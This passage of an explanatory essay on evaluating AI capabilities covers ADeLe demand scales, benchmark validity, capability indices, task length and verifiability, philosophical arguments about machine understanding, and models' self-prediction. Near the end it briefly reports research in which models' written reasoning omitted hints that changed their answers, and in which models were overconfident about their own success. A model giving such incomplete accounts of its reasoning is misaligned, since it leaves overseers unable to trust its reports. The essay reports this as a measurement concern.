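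These differences are too small to settle the matter. With 18 scales, even the geometric average lets high chances on most scales largely offset a low chance on one. If a model has a 98% chance of success on 17 scales and a 12% chance on the last, the geometric average of those chances is 87%, while their product is 9%. So none of the versions that Zhou and colleagues compared was close to a true non-compensatory model.

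### What the benchmarks turned out to test

Because the ratings describe items, they can also show whether a benchmark tests what its developers claim. Zhou and colleagues set two conditions. The benchmark's items should vary in level on the abilities it is meant to test, with an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. The items should also average below 2 on every other scale, so that unrelated demands don't affect the score. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions.

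MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but its items varied most in how much attention a model needed to find the relevant details in a patient's notes. TimeQA is meant to test reasoning about the order of events, but it met the first condition only on the scale for everyday knowledge. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is meant to test logical reasoning, but its items varied mainly in how much knowledge of the applied and social sciences they required.

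Differences like these can explain results that seem to conflict. One of the small DeepSeek models scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the harder half of OlymMATH, all of which supposedly test reasoning. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems with low demands on every scale. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH problems but far more scientific knowledge, so the model's slightly lower score on GPQA isn't evidence of weaker reasoning.

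The two conditions are fairly strict, though. A set of uniformly hard logic problems would fail the first because its levels don't vary, even if it separated the best models well. The researchers also chose the thresholds of 1 and 2 themselves. The ratings for each benchmark are more informative than the finding that all 20 failed.

### What ADeLe cannot measure well

The Volume scale is the closest of the 18 to METR's task length. It measures the time a competent, experienced and motivated person would need to read and complete the task in ideal conditions. Level 1 covers one second to one minute, level 2 up to 10 minutes, level 3 up to 100 minutes and level 4 up to 1,000 minutes (16 hours and 40 minutes). Longer tasks are level 5+.

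Volume differs from METR's measure in three ways. Its times are GPT-4o's estimates rather than records of people at work. They include reading time, so a short question about a long document can have a high Volume, which mixes task length with context length. Volume also doesn't depend on whether the work is one connected task or many separate ones. One of the rubric's examples of level 5+ is checking more than 2,000 simple geography exercises, which METR would count as one short task repeated.

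The ceiling at level 5 makes strong models hard to measure. Zhou and colleagues had very few good items at that level, and the best models solved some of them, so some ability scores above 5 are extrapolations. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of items at level 3 and 80% at level 5. A logistic curve through these two points crosses 50% at level 8.4. If the model solves 75% at level 5 instead, the crossing moves to level 7. The researchers reduce such swings by assuming that every model fails at level 20, but that assumption then affects the score. METR has the same difficulty with models that solve most of its longest tasks.

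ADeLe also works badly for models with uneven abilities. A model with an ability of 6 in logical reasoning and 1 in social science will probably fail an item that requires level 4 in logical reasoning and level 3 in social science, because it lacks the knowledge. But ADeLe counts the item towards logical reasoning, the item's highest demand, and leaves it out when estimating social science. The failure therefore lowers the model's logical reasoning score and doesn't affect its social science score.

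The method relies on these slices because testing every combination of demands would be impossible. Six levels on each of 18 scales give 6^18 combinations, or about 100 trillion. Items that require only one ability would solve the problem, but they are rare because almost every question requires some reading and some knowledge.

#### No scale for verifiability

None of the 18 scales measures verifiability. Unguessability comes closest, but it describes the format of the answer. An essay question and a request for the first 40 digits of pi are both almost impossible to answer correctly by blind guessing, but a program can check only the digits of pi.

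Adding a 19th scale for verifiability to ADeLe would not be enough to estimate its effect, because Zhou and colleagues removed the items that were hard to grade. They accepted only tasks with an objective right answer, and excluded those that called for long passages or had several valid answers. Then they had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade GPT-4o's answers, and dropped about 12% of the remaining items because the two graders did not clearly agree. This made the scores more reliable. Zhou and colleagues think hard-to-grade items are not necessarily easier or harder to solve, but that can't be tested with the items they kept.

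### One factor or several

ADeLe uses a set of abilities chosen in advance. The alternative is to start from the scores and work out how many abilities are needed to explain them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that one ability is enough to describe a model. It applies the one-ability curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items, giving each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so Epoch AI can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers who rebuilt the index matched their scale to Epoch AI's by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

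A single number describes capability less well once people are included. Most people solve nearly all the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI but score close to chance on the science questions in GPQA, and many models show the opposite pattern. A single ability can't explain this, because whoever had more of it would have the higher expected score on both tests, however difficult each test was.

In August 2026, the same researchers therefore extended the index to four abilities, using the compensatory form. They included nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. The four abilities that emerged were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. The extended index predicted held-out scores much better than a version with a single ability did. Part of that gain probably comes from the human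 scores and the puzzles, which a single ability is bound to predict poorly, so the gain is weaker evidence that models differ from each other in four ways.

#### How missing scores limit the answer

Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, or about six scores per test-taker. That leaves little room for error when estimating four abilities, and several sets of abilities can fit the same scores equally well. For example, if a benchmark depends equally on two abilities, models with abilities (3, −1) and (1, 1) get the same expected score. A benchmark that gives the first ability twice the weight would separate them, with weighted sums of 5 and 3, but only if both models have taken it.

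Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the estimation produced two different sets of abilities. The runs still differed when the researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every ability. They converged on one set only when the researchers also assumed that new releases in a model family tend to improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on long practical tasks. That difference alone would shift the date at which models overtake some groups by months or years.

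The four abilities depend on these assumptions, which are reasonable, as well as on the scores. The fourth may only reflect the age of the tests, because nobody had run the older benchmarks that define it on the leading models. The researchers also tried a non-compensatory form, in which strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another, but the estimation did not converge. This suggests there was too little data and is not evidence that strengths offset weaknesses.

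#### Separating ability from model size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that many apparent general factors are a side effect of model size. Larger models tend to be better at everything, so if a sample includes both small and large models, all scores rise together, even if mathematics and reading have nothing else in common.

Suppose a model's score on each of two skills is the sum of a shared effect of model size, with variance 4, and an independent part specific to that skill, with variance 1. The correlation between the skills is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, across all models, but zero among models of the same size. Ignoring size would therefore make the two skills look like one strong general ability, even though they are unrelated once size is accounted for.

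In Kearns's structured capabilities model, size affects a language model's capabilities, the capabilities affect its benchmark scores, and each score also contains some measurement error. Kearns fitted the structured model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a large public collection of scores for open models. It explained the scores more simply than ordinary factor analysis and removed a dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method that derives capabilities from scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size.

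A general factor found in a mixture of small and large models may partly reflect differences in size, which is a good reason to distrust it. But size could also raise a real general ability, as schooling raises many skills at once, and correcting for size would then hide that ability. The distinction also matters little to a buyer comparing two models, since the larger one is better at the measured skills whatever the cause. The correction is also hard to apply to many leading models because their developers don't publish the models' sizes.

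Earlier studies that Kearns reviews disagree on the number of factors. One found three in 29 models, although its statistical fit was below the usual standard. Another, with 591 models, found a general factor that accounted for about two thirds of the variation and a second factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The evidence suggests that there is more than one factor but doesn't establish how many. Complete results for a few dozen models on the same varied tests would probably do more to settle the question than another method of analyzing a table with 94% of its results missing.

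### Whether a capability scale does more than rank models

Some psychometricians argue that the numbers on an index only put test-takers in order, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be as large as a rise from 140 to 150. Their reasoning, as Zhou and colleagues report in their supplement, is that any order-preserving transformation of the estimates gives an equally valid model.

Take models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2. Now replace every ability and every difficulty x with e^x. The logistic curve, with a discrimination of 1, becomes

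P = ability / (ability + difficulty)

and predicts exactly the same chance of success for every model on every item. But the abilities are now 1, 2.7 and 7.4. On the old scale, the two improvements were equal, while on the new one the second is almost three times as large as the first. The scores alone cannot show which scale is right, so they can't show whether progress was steady or accelerating.

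Despite this objection, the gaps between models' scores carry some information. On either scale, each model's odds of success on any item are 2.7 times those of the model before it, which an evaluator can test against results. But evaluators cannot establish from the scores that equal ratios of odds are equal amounts of capability. A claim that progress on an index has sped up is therefore safest when it refers to odds, or to how soon models pass particular benchmarks.

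Zhou and colleagues make the stronger claim that, on their own scales, an item at level 6 has twice the demand of one at level 3. They explain this as the log-odds of success halving when the level doubles, but their logistic curve does not have that property. For a model with an ability of 6 and a slope of 1, the log-odds fall from 5 at level 1 to 4 at level 2, whereas halving would give 2.5. The rule about the share of people who can solve an item is a better basis for the levels. It makes them similar to earthquake magnitudes, where each step is a tenfold change and magnitude 6 is not twice magnitude 3.

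When a scale measures several abilities, it may not give a single ranking of models. A model with abilities (3, −1) is better at the first skill than a model with (1, 1) but worse at the second, so their order depends on how much each skill matters.

### Why human time is not enough

Human working time avoids part of the ranking problem because its unit doesn't depend on the models. A two-hour task takes people twice as long as a one-hour task, whichever models attempt them. But time would be a sufficient measure of difficulty only if knowing more about a task than its working time didn't help predict whether a model would succeed.

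Several earlier results show that properties other than a task's length help predict whether a model will solve it. GPT-5 always solved some two-hour tasks and never solved others, and models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. In an example from the ADeLe paper, doing ten easy additions takes longer than doing one and gives more chances for error, but requires no more quantitative reasoning.

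Adding the other 16 scales to Volume, Atypicality and Unguessability raised prediction accuracy on familiar tasks from 0.74 to 0.84. Some of the gain could come from the other ratings partly correcting errors in GPT-4o's time estimates. Measuring how long people take on the tasks would allow a stricter test.

METR can still use the time humans take on tasks to measure a trend. If long and short tasks have the same mix of other properties, and that mix stays the same from year to year, a longer horizon means better performance on that mix. But if the mix changes with length, so that longer tasks also have longer inputs and results that are harder to check, the decline in success on long tasks combines the effects of task length, input length and difficulty of checking.

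### A regression with length, context and verifiability

An evaluator could estimate the three effects together with a regression, which is a formula that predicts an outcome from several measurements. Let t be the number of doublings of task length above one hour and c the number of doublings of context length above 16,000 tokens. Let v be 1 if there is a quick, agreed way to check the result and 0 if there is not. An illustrative regression for one model, with invented coefficients, is

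Log-odds of success = 0.5 − 0.6t − 0.2c + 1.0v − 0.05tc + 0.2tv + 0.1cv

The last three terms are interactions, which let the effect of one property depend on another. With 16,000 tokens of context, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.6 for uncheckable tasks but by only 0.4 for checkable ones, because of the term 0.2tv. Qin and colleagues found a small interaction between context length and the dispersion of the evidence.

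For a checkable eight-hour task with 64,000 tokens, t is 3, c is 2 and v is 1. The log-odds are 0.5 − 1.8 − 0.4 + 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.2, and sigmoid(−0.2) is 45%. The table gives the other combinations.

| Task length | Context length | Checkable | Uncheckable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16,000 tokens | 82% | 62% |
| 1 hour | 64,000 tokens | 79% | 52% |
| 8 hours | 16,000 tokens | 57% | 21% |
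| 8 hours | 64,000 tokens | 45% | 12% |

This model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, depends on both context length and whether the task is checkable. With 16,000 tokens of context, the horizon is about 13 hours for checkable tasks and 1.8 hours for uncheckable ones. With 64,000 tokens, it drops to about 6 hours for checkable tasks and 1.1 hours for uncheckable ones.

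Real data suggest that leaving out interactions makes predictions somewhat worse. In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues tried a regression without interaction terms on ADeLe's ratings. It scored 0.80 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks, while the random forest, which can combine ratings in more complicated ways, scored 0.84 and 0.75. The difference could also come from nonlinear effects of individual ratings.

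#### The missing combination

Existing benchmarks contain short and longer checkable tasks, a few short uncheckable ones, and hardly any long uncheckable ones. This makes it impossible to estimate the full regression, however many results there are.

Suppose the context is fixed at 16,000 tokens and the evaluator knows three of the four success rates exactly: 82% for one-hour checkable tasks, 57% for eight-hour checkable tasks, and 62% for one-hour uncheckable tasks. These rates determine the effect of length on checkable tasks and the effect of verifiability on short ones, but estimating the coefficient of tv requires results from long uncheckable tasks.

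| Coefficient of tv | Predicted success on uncheckable eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 48% |
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 21% |

All three versions fit the known results perfectly once the other coefficients are adjusted. An evaluator who leaves out the interaction gets 33%, but only by assuming that length lowers performance equally on both kinds of task. People who doubt the benchmark trends want to know whether that assumption is true.

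Task length and context length cause a milder form of the same problem. Agents usually collect more text as they work, so the two rise together. If they always doubled together, −0.6t − 0.2c would give the same predictions as −0.8t, and no amount of data could separate their effects. If their correlation is 0.95, the effects can be separated, but each estimate is about 3.2 times as uncertain as it would be with no correlation, and making up for this takes roughly ten times as many tasks.

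If software tests score the checkable tasks and experts score the rest, the coefficient of v also includes the difference between how tests and experts grade. This difference could be large, since in METR's study, maintainers rejected about half of the software repairs that passed the tests. The same experts should therefore grade both kinds of task, even where tests are available.

#### How many tasks it would take

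An evaluator would have to build tasks for the missing combinations of task length, verifiability and context length, so that each combination has a similar number of tasks. Context length is the easiest to control, because the same task can be given with more or less surrounding text. Task length and verifiability are harder to control, because changing either usually changes the task itself.

If the true coefficient of tv is 0.2, the interaction between one-hour and eight-hour tasks is 0.6 in log-odds. With the success rates in the first table and one attempt per task, we would need about 460 tasks of each of the four kinds to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated attempts at the same tasks would help only a little if models solve most tasks either every time or never. Timing one person on each of the 460 long uncheckable tasks would take about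 3,700 hours, compared with 2,529 hours for all the timed attempts in METR's 2025 paper. Experts would then have to grade the results.

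## The case for assessing capability rather than understanding

The measurements so far record what models do under stated conditions, and none requires deciding whether a model understands its task, which is the question many people would ask first. There is a good argument that most decisions about using a model do not depend on the answer, but the argument has limits.

### What "understands" can mean

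Suppose a law firm is considering a model for reviewing leases. One partner says that the model understands leases, and another says that it only imitates text about them. They ask the model, and its output is that it understands leases very well. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because the output could also be imitation. Models learn from text by people, who often write that they understand things.

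The partners may not disagree. The forum post *Whether LLMs “understand” anything is mostly a terminological dispute* lists four claims that people make with the word "understand". Some people mean that the numbers inside the model encode a representation of the subject, or a general reasoning ability that covers this subject and many others. Others also require the model to distinguish its picture of the world from the world itself, or to reason slowly and explicitly like a person. One partner could be right that the model has a representation of the subject, while the other is right that it doesn't reason like a human.

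In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues sort definitions of understanding into two main groups. Model-based accounts define understanding as having the right internal structure, while ability-based accounts define it as performing well. Either kind can add further requirements, such as subjective experience or a history of contact with the thing understood.

They illustrate the difference with two invented programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements. EQUATION calculates the distance as 0.5 × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. LOOK-UP gets 83% of a test right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air friction. Two people who agree on all these facts can still disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Someone who equates understanding with test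 performance will choose LOOK-UP, while someone who looks for the underlying law inside the program will choose EQUATION.

### The argument and its premises

The case for assessing capability has three premises:

1. A decision about relying on a model depends on what the model will do.
2. A capability claim states the conditions under which it can fail.
3. People who disagree about whether a model understands something often predict the same behavior.

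If these are true, an assessment meant to guide such a decision should report the model's capabilities, because knowing whether the model understands usually wouldn't change the decision.

The first premise holds for the law firm, which needs to know how often the model will miss a clause and what a miss will cost. It doesn't hold for every decision about AI. Chen and colleagues suggest that performance may matter most when an AI system is a tool, but that its internal structure matters more to a scientist who studies it to learn about human thought. People may also care whether an AI therapist or companion experiences anything. What people owe to a machine that can feel is a moral question, which its record of successes at work cannot answer.

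Two claims illustrate the second premise. The first is "the model understands leases", and the second is "the model finds at least 95% of termination clauses in English leases of up to 100 pages, given the whole lease and these instructions". Suppose a tester tries 200 leases with one such clause each, and the model finds 178 of the clauses. If the true rate were 95%, a result this low would occur in well under 1% of tests, so the second claim is almost certainly false. The result doesn't settle the first claim, because its supporters can call the 22 misses slips and its opponents can just as easily call the 178 successes imitation.

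People usually state claims about capability in a more testable form than claims about understanding, but capability claims can also be too vague to test. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, gives an example from the AI policies of SAGE, an academic publisher, and the Association for Psychological Science, which state that language models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin would ask instead which creative or critical tasks are meant, and how reliably a particular system performs them under documented conditions. Claims about understanding can also be precise enough to be shown false, such as the claim that a model represents the positions of the pieces on a game board.

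The third premise is qualified by the word "often". After seeing the test, both partners would probably expect the model to find about nine in ten clauses in similar leases. But the partner who suspects imitation might expect more misses in leases with an unfamiliar kind of clause, and they can test the model on some of those. Where their predictions are the same, no test of the model's behavior can settle the argument, and the firm does not need to settle it.

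### Turing's replacement question

Alan Turing did something similar in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which opens with the question "Can machines think?" and then replaces it with another. Defining "machine" and "think" by their normal use would turn the question into a survey of how people use the words, which he considered absurd. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, quotes Turing's judgment that the original question was "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

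Turing based his replacement question on a party game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. He asked whether a computer could do well in the man's place. He believed that by the end of the twentieth century, people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, not by chance. Turing replied that nobody can check other people's feelings either. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, objects that we have much more evidence about people. When someone reports pain, we also know that they have a nervous system, a body that can be injured and a childhood in which they learned the word. This objection is strong if the question is whether a machine feels pain, but it has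 little force for the law firm, which can judge a model as it would judge a clerk, by its record of finding clauses.

Turing's game is a poor model for a capability test in other ways. Rapaport points out that there is no single Turing test and that the result depends on the judge. An ordinary user having a friendly chat may think a model is intelligent, while an expert who probes for weaknesses may not. The game also measures resemblance to people, so a computer would have to hide any ability that people lack, such as instant arithmetic.

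Another version of the game in Turing's paper leaves out the human competitor and is closer to modern assessment. Turing compares it to an oral examination, which shows whether someone "really understands something" or has learned it "parrot fashion". The examiner does this by testing whether the candidate can answer follow-up questions that a memorized answer would not cover.

Rapaport thinks Turing was right that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a model to be intelligent. But he adds that passing a Turing test is irrelevant to the problems caused by taking a model's answers at face value. Someone who accepts the AI summary shown above search results is treating it like an expert's answer without knowing how often such summaries are correct.

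### A definition of capability

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin developed the account that defines a capability by what a model does when it "tries". They begin with the simpler definition that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions, which include the prompt and the method of choosing each token.

That definition counts too much. Suppose the prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct, but only by coincidence. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition, which gives roughly this definition:

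*A model can do a task if and only if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds on those questions where its output is best explained as being directed at the task.*

They call this "trying" for short, without assuming that a model has a will. One way to check for it is to change the input. If a model's output is directed at adding the numbers in "what is 23 + 34?", it should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". The answer does not have to be correct, because a model can try to add and make a mistake.

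Suppose a tester gives a model 200 such sums with an ordinary prompt. On 40, the model writes about something else or gives answers that change with the wording. The other 160 answers pass the check, and 152 of them are correct, so the model's success rate when it "tries" is 95%. If the tester defined "reliably" as at least 90%, the model can add two-digit numbers. With the prompt to answer 57, every answer fails the check, so those answers don't show whether the model can add.

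The model's overall success rate is 152 / 200, or only 76%. A customer who needs a sum has no reason to care whether a wrong answer came from adding incorrectly or from not attempting the addition. An assessment should therefore report both the success rate on attempted sums, which shows what a better prompt might achieve, and the overall success rate, which shows what the customer will get with the present prompt.

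The same distinction helps with refusals. Training a model to decline harmful requests can make it attempt them less often without removing its ability to carry them out. A filter that blocks every harmful answer removes the capability from the product but not from the model. Regulators need to know the model's capability if they are worried about theft of the model, and the product's if they are worried about ordinary users.

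The check for trying does not always work. In translation, almost any change to the input should change the output, so there are few irrelevant changes to test. The result also means little if most answers fail the check, because the remaining questions may be unusually easy. The check also cannot distinguish "genuine" understanding of language from any other process that produces the same behavior. This matters little when choosing a model, because two processes that behave the same under all relevant conditions will do the same work.

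### Three thought experiments

#### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese locked in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in messages in Chinese, and the person follows the book to choose the symbols to send back. The replies seem to come from a Chinese speaker, but Searle argues that the person understands none of them, and that a computer running a program would be in the same position.

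One well-known reply to the Chinese room argument is that the whole room understands Chinese, even though the person inside does not. An evaluator doesn't have to decide whether that is right, but does have to specify which system a claim is about. The person can answer letters in Chinese only with the book, and in the same way an agent's score belongs to the model and harness together. The thought experiment also assumes that the replies are good, so it gives no reason to expect worse replies from a real system. A test could still show that the room is useless in practice if following the book took a year per letter.

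#### Block's look-up table

The philosopher Ned Block described an even simpler machine in 1981. It stores a sensible reply for every conversation that could occur within a time limit and looks up the right one. Such a machine could pass any conversational test of that length without doing anything most people would call thinking. Konigsberg uses the example to show that two systems can behave identically through completely different internal processes.

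Nobody could build Block's machine, though. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 1,000^100, or 10^300, possible sequences of 100 words. Even if only one in 10^100 makes sense, that leaves 10^200, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Any real table covers a tiny share of the possible conversations and will fail on the rest, as LOOK-UP does with a time that is not in its table. A tester can therefore expose a real table by asking new questions. If a table covered everything a user would ever ask, the user could rely on it as much as on any other system with the same answers.

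#### Bender and Koller's octopus

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about language models in which two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus listens in and learns which messages tend to follow which, although it has never seen anything they describe. It then cuts the cable and replies in one person's place. It can keep up small talk, but when the other person says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller conclude that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone.

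Unlike Searle's and Block's examples, the octopus example predicts a failure, which makes it more useful for assessment. A tester could describe physical problems that are unlikely to appear in any text, ask a model for instructions, and have people follow them with real materials. If the instructions regularly fail, the model lacks a capability that matters, but if they work, the example is a poor guide to what the model can do.

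A success would not refute Bender and Koller's claim about meaning. Today's models also learn from more than the octopus did, since their training data includes many descriptions of bears and sticks and, increasingly, images. Some philosophers think that a model's words can refer to real strawberries because people who had seen strawberries wrote the training text. Others think that reference requires senses or an intention to communicate. Chen and colleagues say that both sides want a suitable connection between words and the world but disagree about what counts as one. A model's training history is evidence about where it might fail, but once the instructions have worked in a wide range of tests, that history adds little to a forecast of how the model will do on similar problems.

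### Identical outputs from different processes

Konigsberg makes a more direct case against relying on behavior. A test shows a model's output but not which of the possible mechanisms produced it. Two models may give the same answer to a mathematics problem, one by splitting it into parts and applying a rule to each, the other by matching it to a similar problem from its training. Konigsberg argues that these processes deserve different judgments about intelligence, so better benchmarks of the same kind cannot settle whether a model reasons.

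The paper compares AI evaluation to behaviorism, the school of psychology that accepted only observable behavior as evidence. In the late 1950s, psychologists began to test theories about internal processes. In a 1971 experiment, people looked at two drawings and judged whether they showed the same object from different angles. Their response times rose by about one second for every 60 degrees between the two views. This suggested that they were rotating an image in their minds, which their right and wrong answers alone would not have shown.

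But response times are also behavior, so the psychologists learned about the process by measuring more of what people did. Konigsberg treats tests that alter a problem's wording as a step beyond the behavioral approach, but these tests also compare inputs with outputs. The argument is therefore a convincing reason not to draw conclusions from a single benchmark score, but a weaker reason not to draw them from a wide range of behavior. Block's example shows that even a wide range of behavior would leave some ambiguity in principle.

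Konigsberg is right that identical outputs cannot establish intelligence if intelligence requires a particular kind of process. The ambiguity matters less for forecasting performance under the conditions of the test, where Konigsberg grants that behavioral evidence is enough to show whether a system performs reliably. The process becomes important when the conditions change, because two models that did equally well on the old tasks may do very differently on new ones.

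Suppose a model has solved 90% of familiar tasks, and an evaluator thinks it equally likely that the model applies a general rule or relies on memorized examples. It would solve 88% of new tasks if it applies a rule, but only 30% if it relies on memorized examples. The evaluator therefore forecasts a 59% chance that the model will solve a new task, the average of the two rates. The model then solves eight of ten new tasks. This result is about 160 times as likely if the model applies a rule, so the probability that it does rises to about 99%, and the forecast for the next new task rises to almost 88%.

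In this example, ten tasks removed nearly all of the uncertainty without any evidence from inside the model. Real models are harder to assess because they may use a rule for some tasks and memory for others. The new tasks also have to resemble those the model will be given later.

Evidence from inside a model would be most valuable where such tests are impossible, for example because a situation is rare or too dangerous to stage. Chen and colleagues describe two examples of what this evidence might look like. In the first, researchers trained a model on legal moves in the board game Othello and could recover the state of the board from its internal activity. In the second, a model predicted taxi routes well, but sequences of its predictions implied a map with impossible streets. One might expect that model to do badly when a road closes, but its ordinary score does not show this weakness.

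So far, methods for examining a model's internals work only under limited conditions, and they can be unreliable. A model could also contain the right representation without using it, much as a student can know a formula and keep misapplying it. For now, internal evidence is more useful for suggesting which tests to run on a model's outputs than for replacing those tests.

### Understanding as a reason to expect success on new tasks

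The argument for assessing capability has a serious weakness if understanding predicts something that test scores do not. People who understand arithmetic can solve sums they have never seen. Konigsberg gives the example of a diagnostic tool used on a patient whose combination of symptoms does not appear in the medical literature. A tool that works out what the symptoms mean together may reach the right diagnosis, while one that matches the patient to earlier cases may not. A hospital that knew which kind of tool it had could better predict how the tool would perform on patients who were not in the test.

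One can accept all of this and still assess capability, because "it will also succeed on new combinations of symptoms" is a capability claim that covers a wider range of tasks than "it succeeds on cases like those in the benchmark". The hospital can make the claim precise by stating which symptoms it covers, how unusual the combinations are and what success rate it needs. It can then test the tool on recent patients whose cases nobody has published. If the tool passes, the hospital has learned what it wanted to know from the claim that the tool "understands".

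The choice between the two programs for falling objects depends on the range of tasks. Suppose LOOK-UP is right 83% of the time when a request is in its table and never otherwise, while EQUATION is right 76% of the time on all requests. If a share s of requests is not in the table, LOOK-UP's overall success rate is 83% × (1 − s), which falls below 76% once s exceeds about 8%. Below that share, LOOK-UP is the better choice, even if EQUATION can more plausibly be said to understand gravity.

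However, nobody can test every new combination of symptoms, so a claim about a wide range always goes beyond the evidence. An evaluator needs a reason to think that the untested cases resemble the tested ones, and a theory of how the model works can provide one. If EQUATION applies a formula, its answers for 2.5 and 3.5 seconds will probably be about as accurate as its answers for two and three, but if LOOK-UP has a table, its success on two and three seconds is no evidence that it will succeed on 2.5.

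In this way, claims about understanding can support a forecast, but they do not replace it. They can also lead people to expect too much of a program. Someone told that EQUATION "understands falling objects" might trust its answer for a feather, which falls much more slowly than the formula predicts because of air resistance. A hypothesis about the mechanism, such as "it uses a formula that ignores air", supports better predictions because it also identifies where the program will fail.

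The word "understands" is particularly risky because people apply the expectations they have of each other to models. A person who passes the bar exam has usually also studied cases for years and can explain the law to a client, so the exam is a reasonable guide to those abilities in people. According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the exam without any experience of legal practice. Its score may not predict the other abilities, which is a question of construct validity. A firm that wants those abilities should test each one separately.

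### How well models predict their own success

A model's claim that it understands leases is hard to test. If it instead estimates that it has a 90% chance of finding a clause, an evaluator can collect many such estimates and compare them with how often it succeeds. Predicting its own success is therefore another capability, which a model can have to a greater or lesser degree.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this ability. Every model they tested was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. An invented example with 100 tasks shows how both can be true:

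| Model's estimate of success | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| 70% | 50 | 15 (30%) |

The model's estimates imply that it will solve 80 tasks, but it solves only 45, so the estimates are badly overconfident. Still, it does better on tasks where its estimate is higher. On the measure that Zhou and colleagues used for ADeLe's predictors, its estimates score about 0.65 (counting ties as half), compared with 0.5 for guessing. An evaluator could use these estimates on similar tasks by treating "90%" as 60% and "70%" as 30%.

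Without such a correction, overconfidence leads to bad decisions. Suppose an agent can accept a job that earns $100 if it succeeds and costs $100 if it fails. If the agent estimates a 70% chance of success when the true chance is 30%, accepting appears to earn $40 on average but actually loses $40. Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates, so their poor results came mainly from those estimates.

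Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would solve, although Claude models did improve. A model's general capability is therefore a poor guide to how reliably it predicts its own success. Including examples of earlier failures in the context made some models less overconfident and significantly improved their decisions, but other models did not adjust.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) also found that models were poor at predicting their own responses, including whether they would refuse a request. In one experiment, the researchers asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew. The task is possible because some problems are easier to create than to solve. For instance, a model could use a calculator to multiply two large primes,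 then ask which of four numbers divides the result and require an answer without the calculator.

A model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of its limits or methods. Konigsberg cites experiments in which researchers' hints at an answer changed the model's choice, but its written reasoning did not mention them. To find out whether a hint matters, evaluators should run the question with and without it instead of asking the model.

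Self-estimates could be most useful during long jobs, when an agent has to decide whether to continue or ask for help. Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks, and that reasoning models did no better than others. A correction based on estimates from the start of a job would therefore be too small later, so the evaluator has to measure the estimates at several stages.

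## When a correct answer does not show the capability it is meant to show

Evaluators have to depend on test results because models' estimates of their own success are unreliable, but test results can also mislead. A model may reach correct answers by a method that fails on other tasks, or it may fail a test but succeed at the same task under better conditions.

### Scores that are too high

Memorization can inflate scores. Models learn from public text, which can include test items and their answers, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggested. An evaluator can check for this by writing new items of the same kind and comparing scores on the old and new ones.

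*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) describes a check for memorization. Decompiling a finished program gives readable code without the original function names, and a language model can suggest new ones. It might work out a name from what the function does, or it might recognize the function from public code. To tell these apart, the researchers wrote new functions. They acknowledge that, because they expected the models to do badly, they may have unintentionally written functions that are hard to name. They recommend having someone who doesn't know the hypothesis write the functions. Another check is to ask people to name both the public and the new functions from their behavior alone. If people also do worse on the new ones, the models' lower scores are weak evidence of memorization.

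Guessing also raises scores. If a model can answer a share k of multiple-choice questions and guesses the rest at random, then

k = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

With four options, chance is 25%, so a score of 70% gives k = (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 60%, where k is the estimated share of questions the model can answer without guessing. The correction is too small if the model can rule out some options, because its guesses are then right more than 25% of the time.

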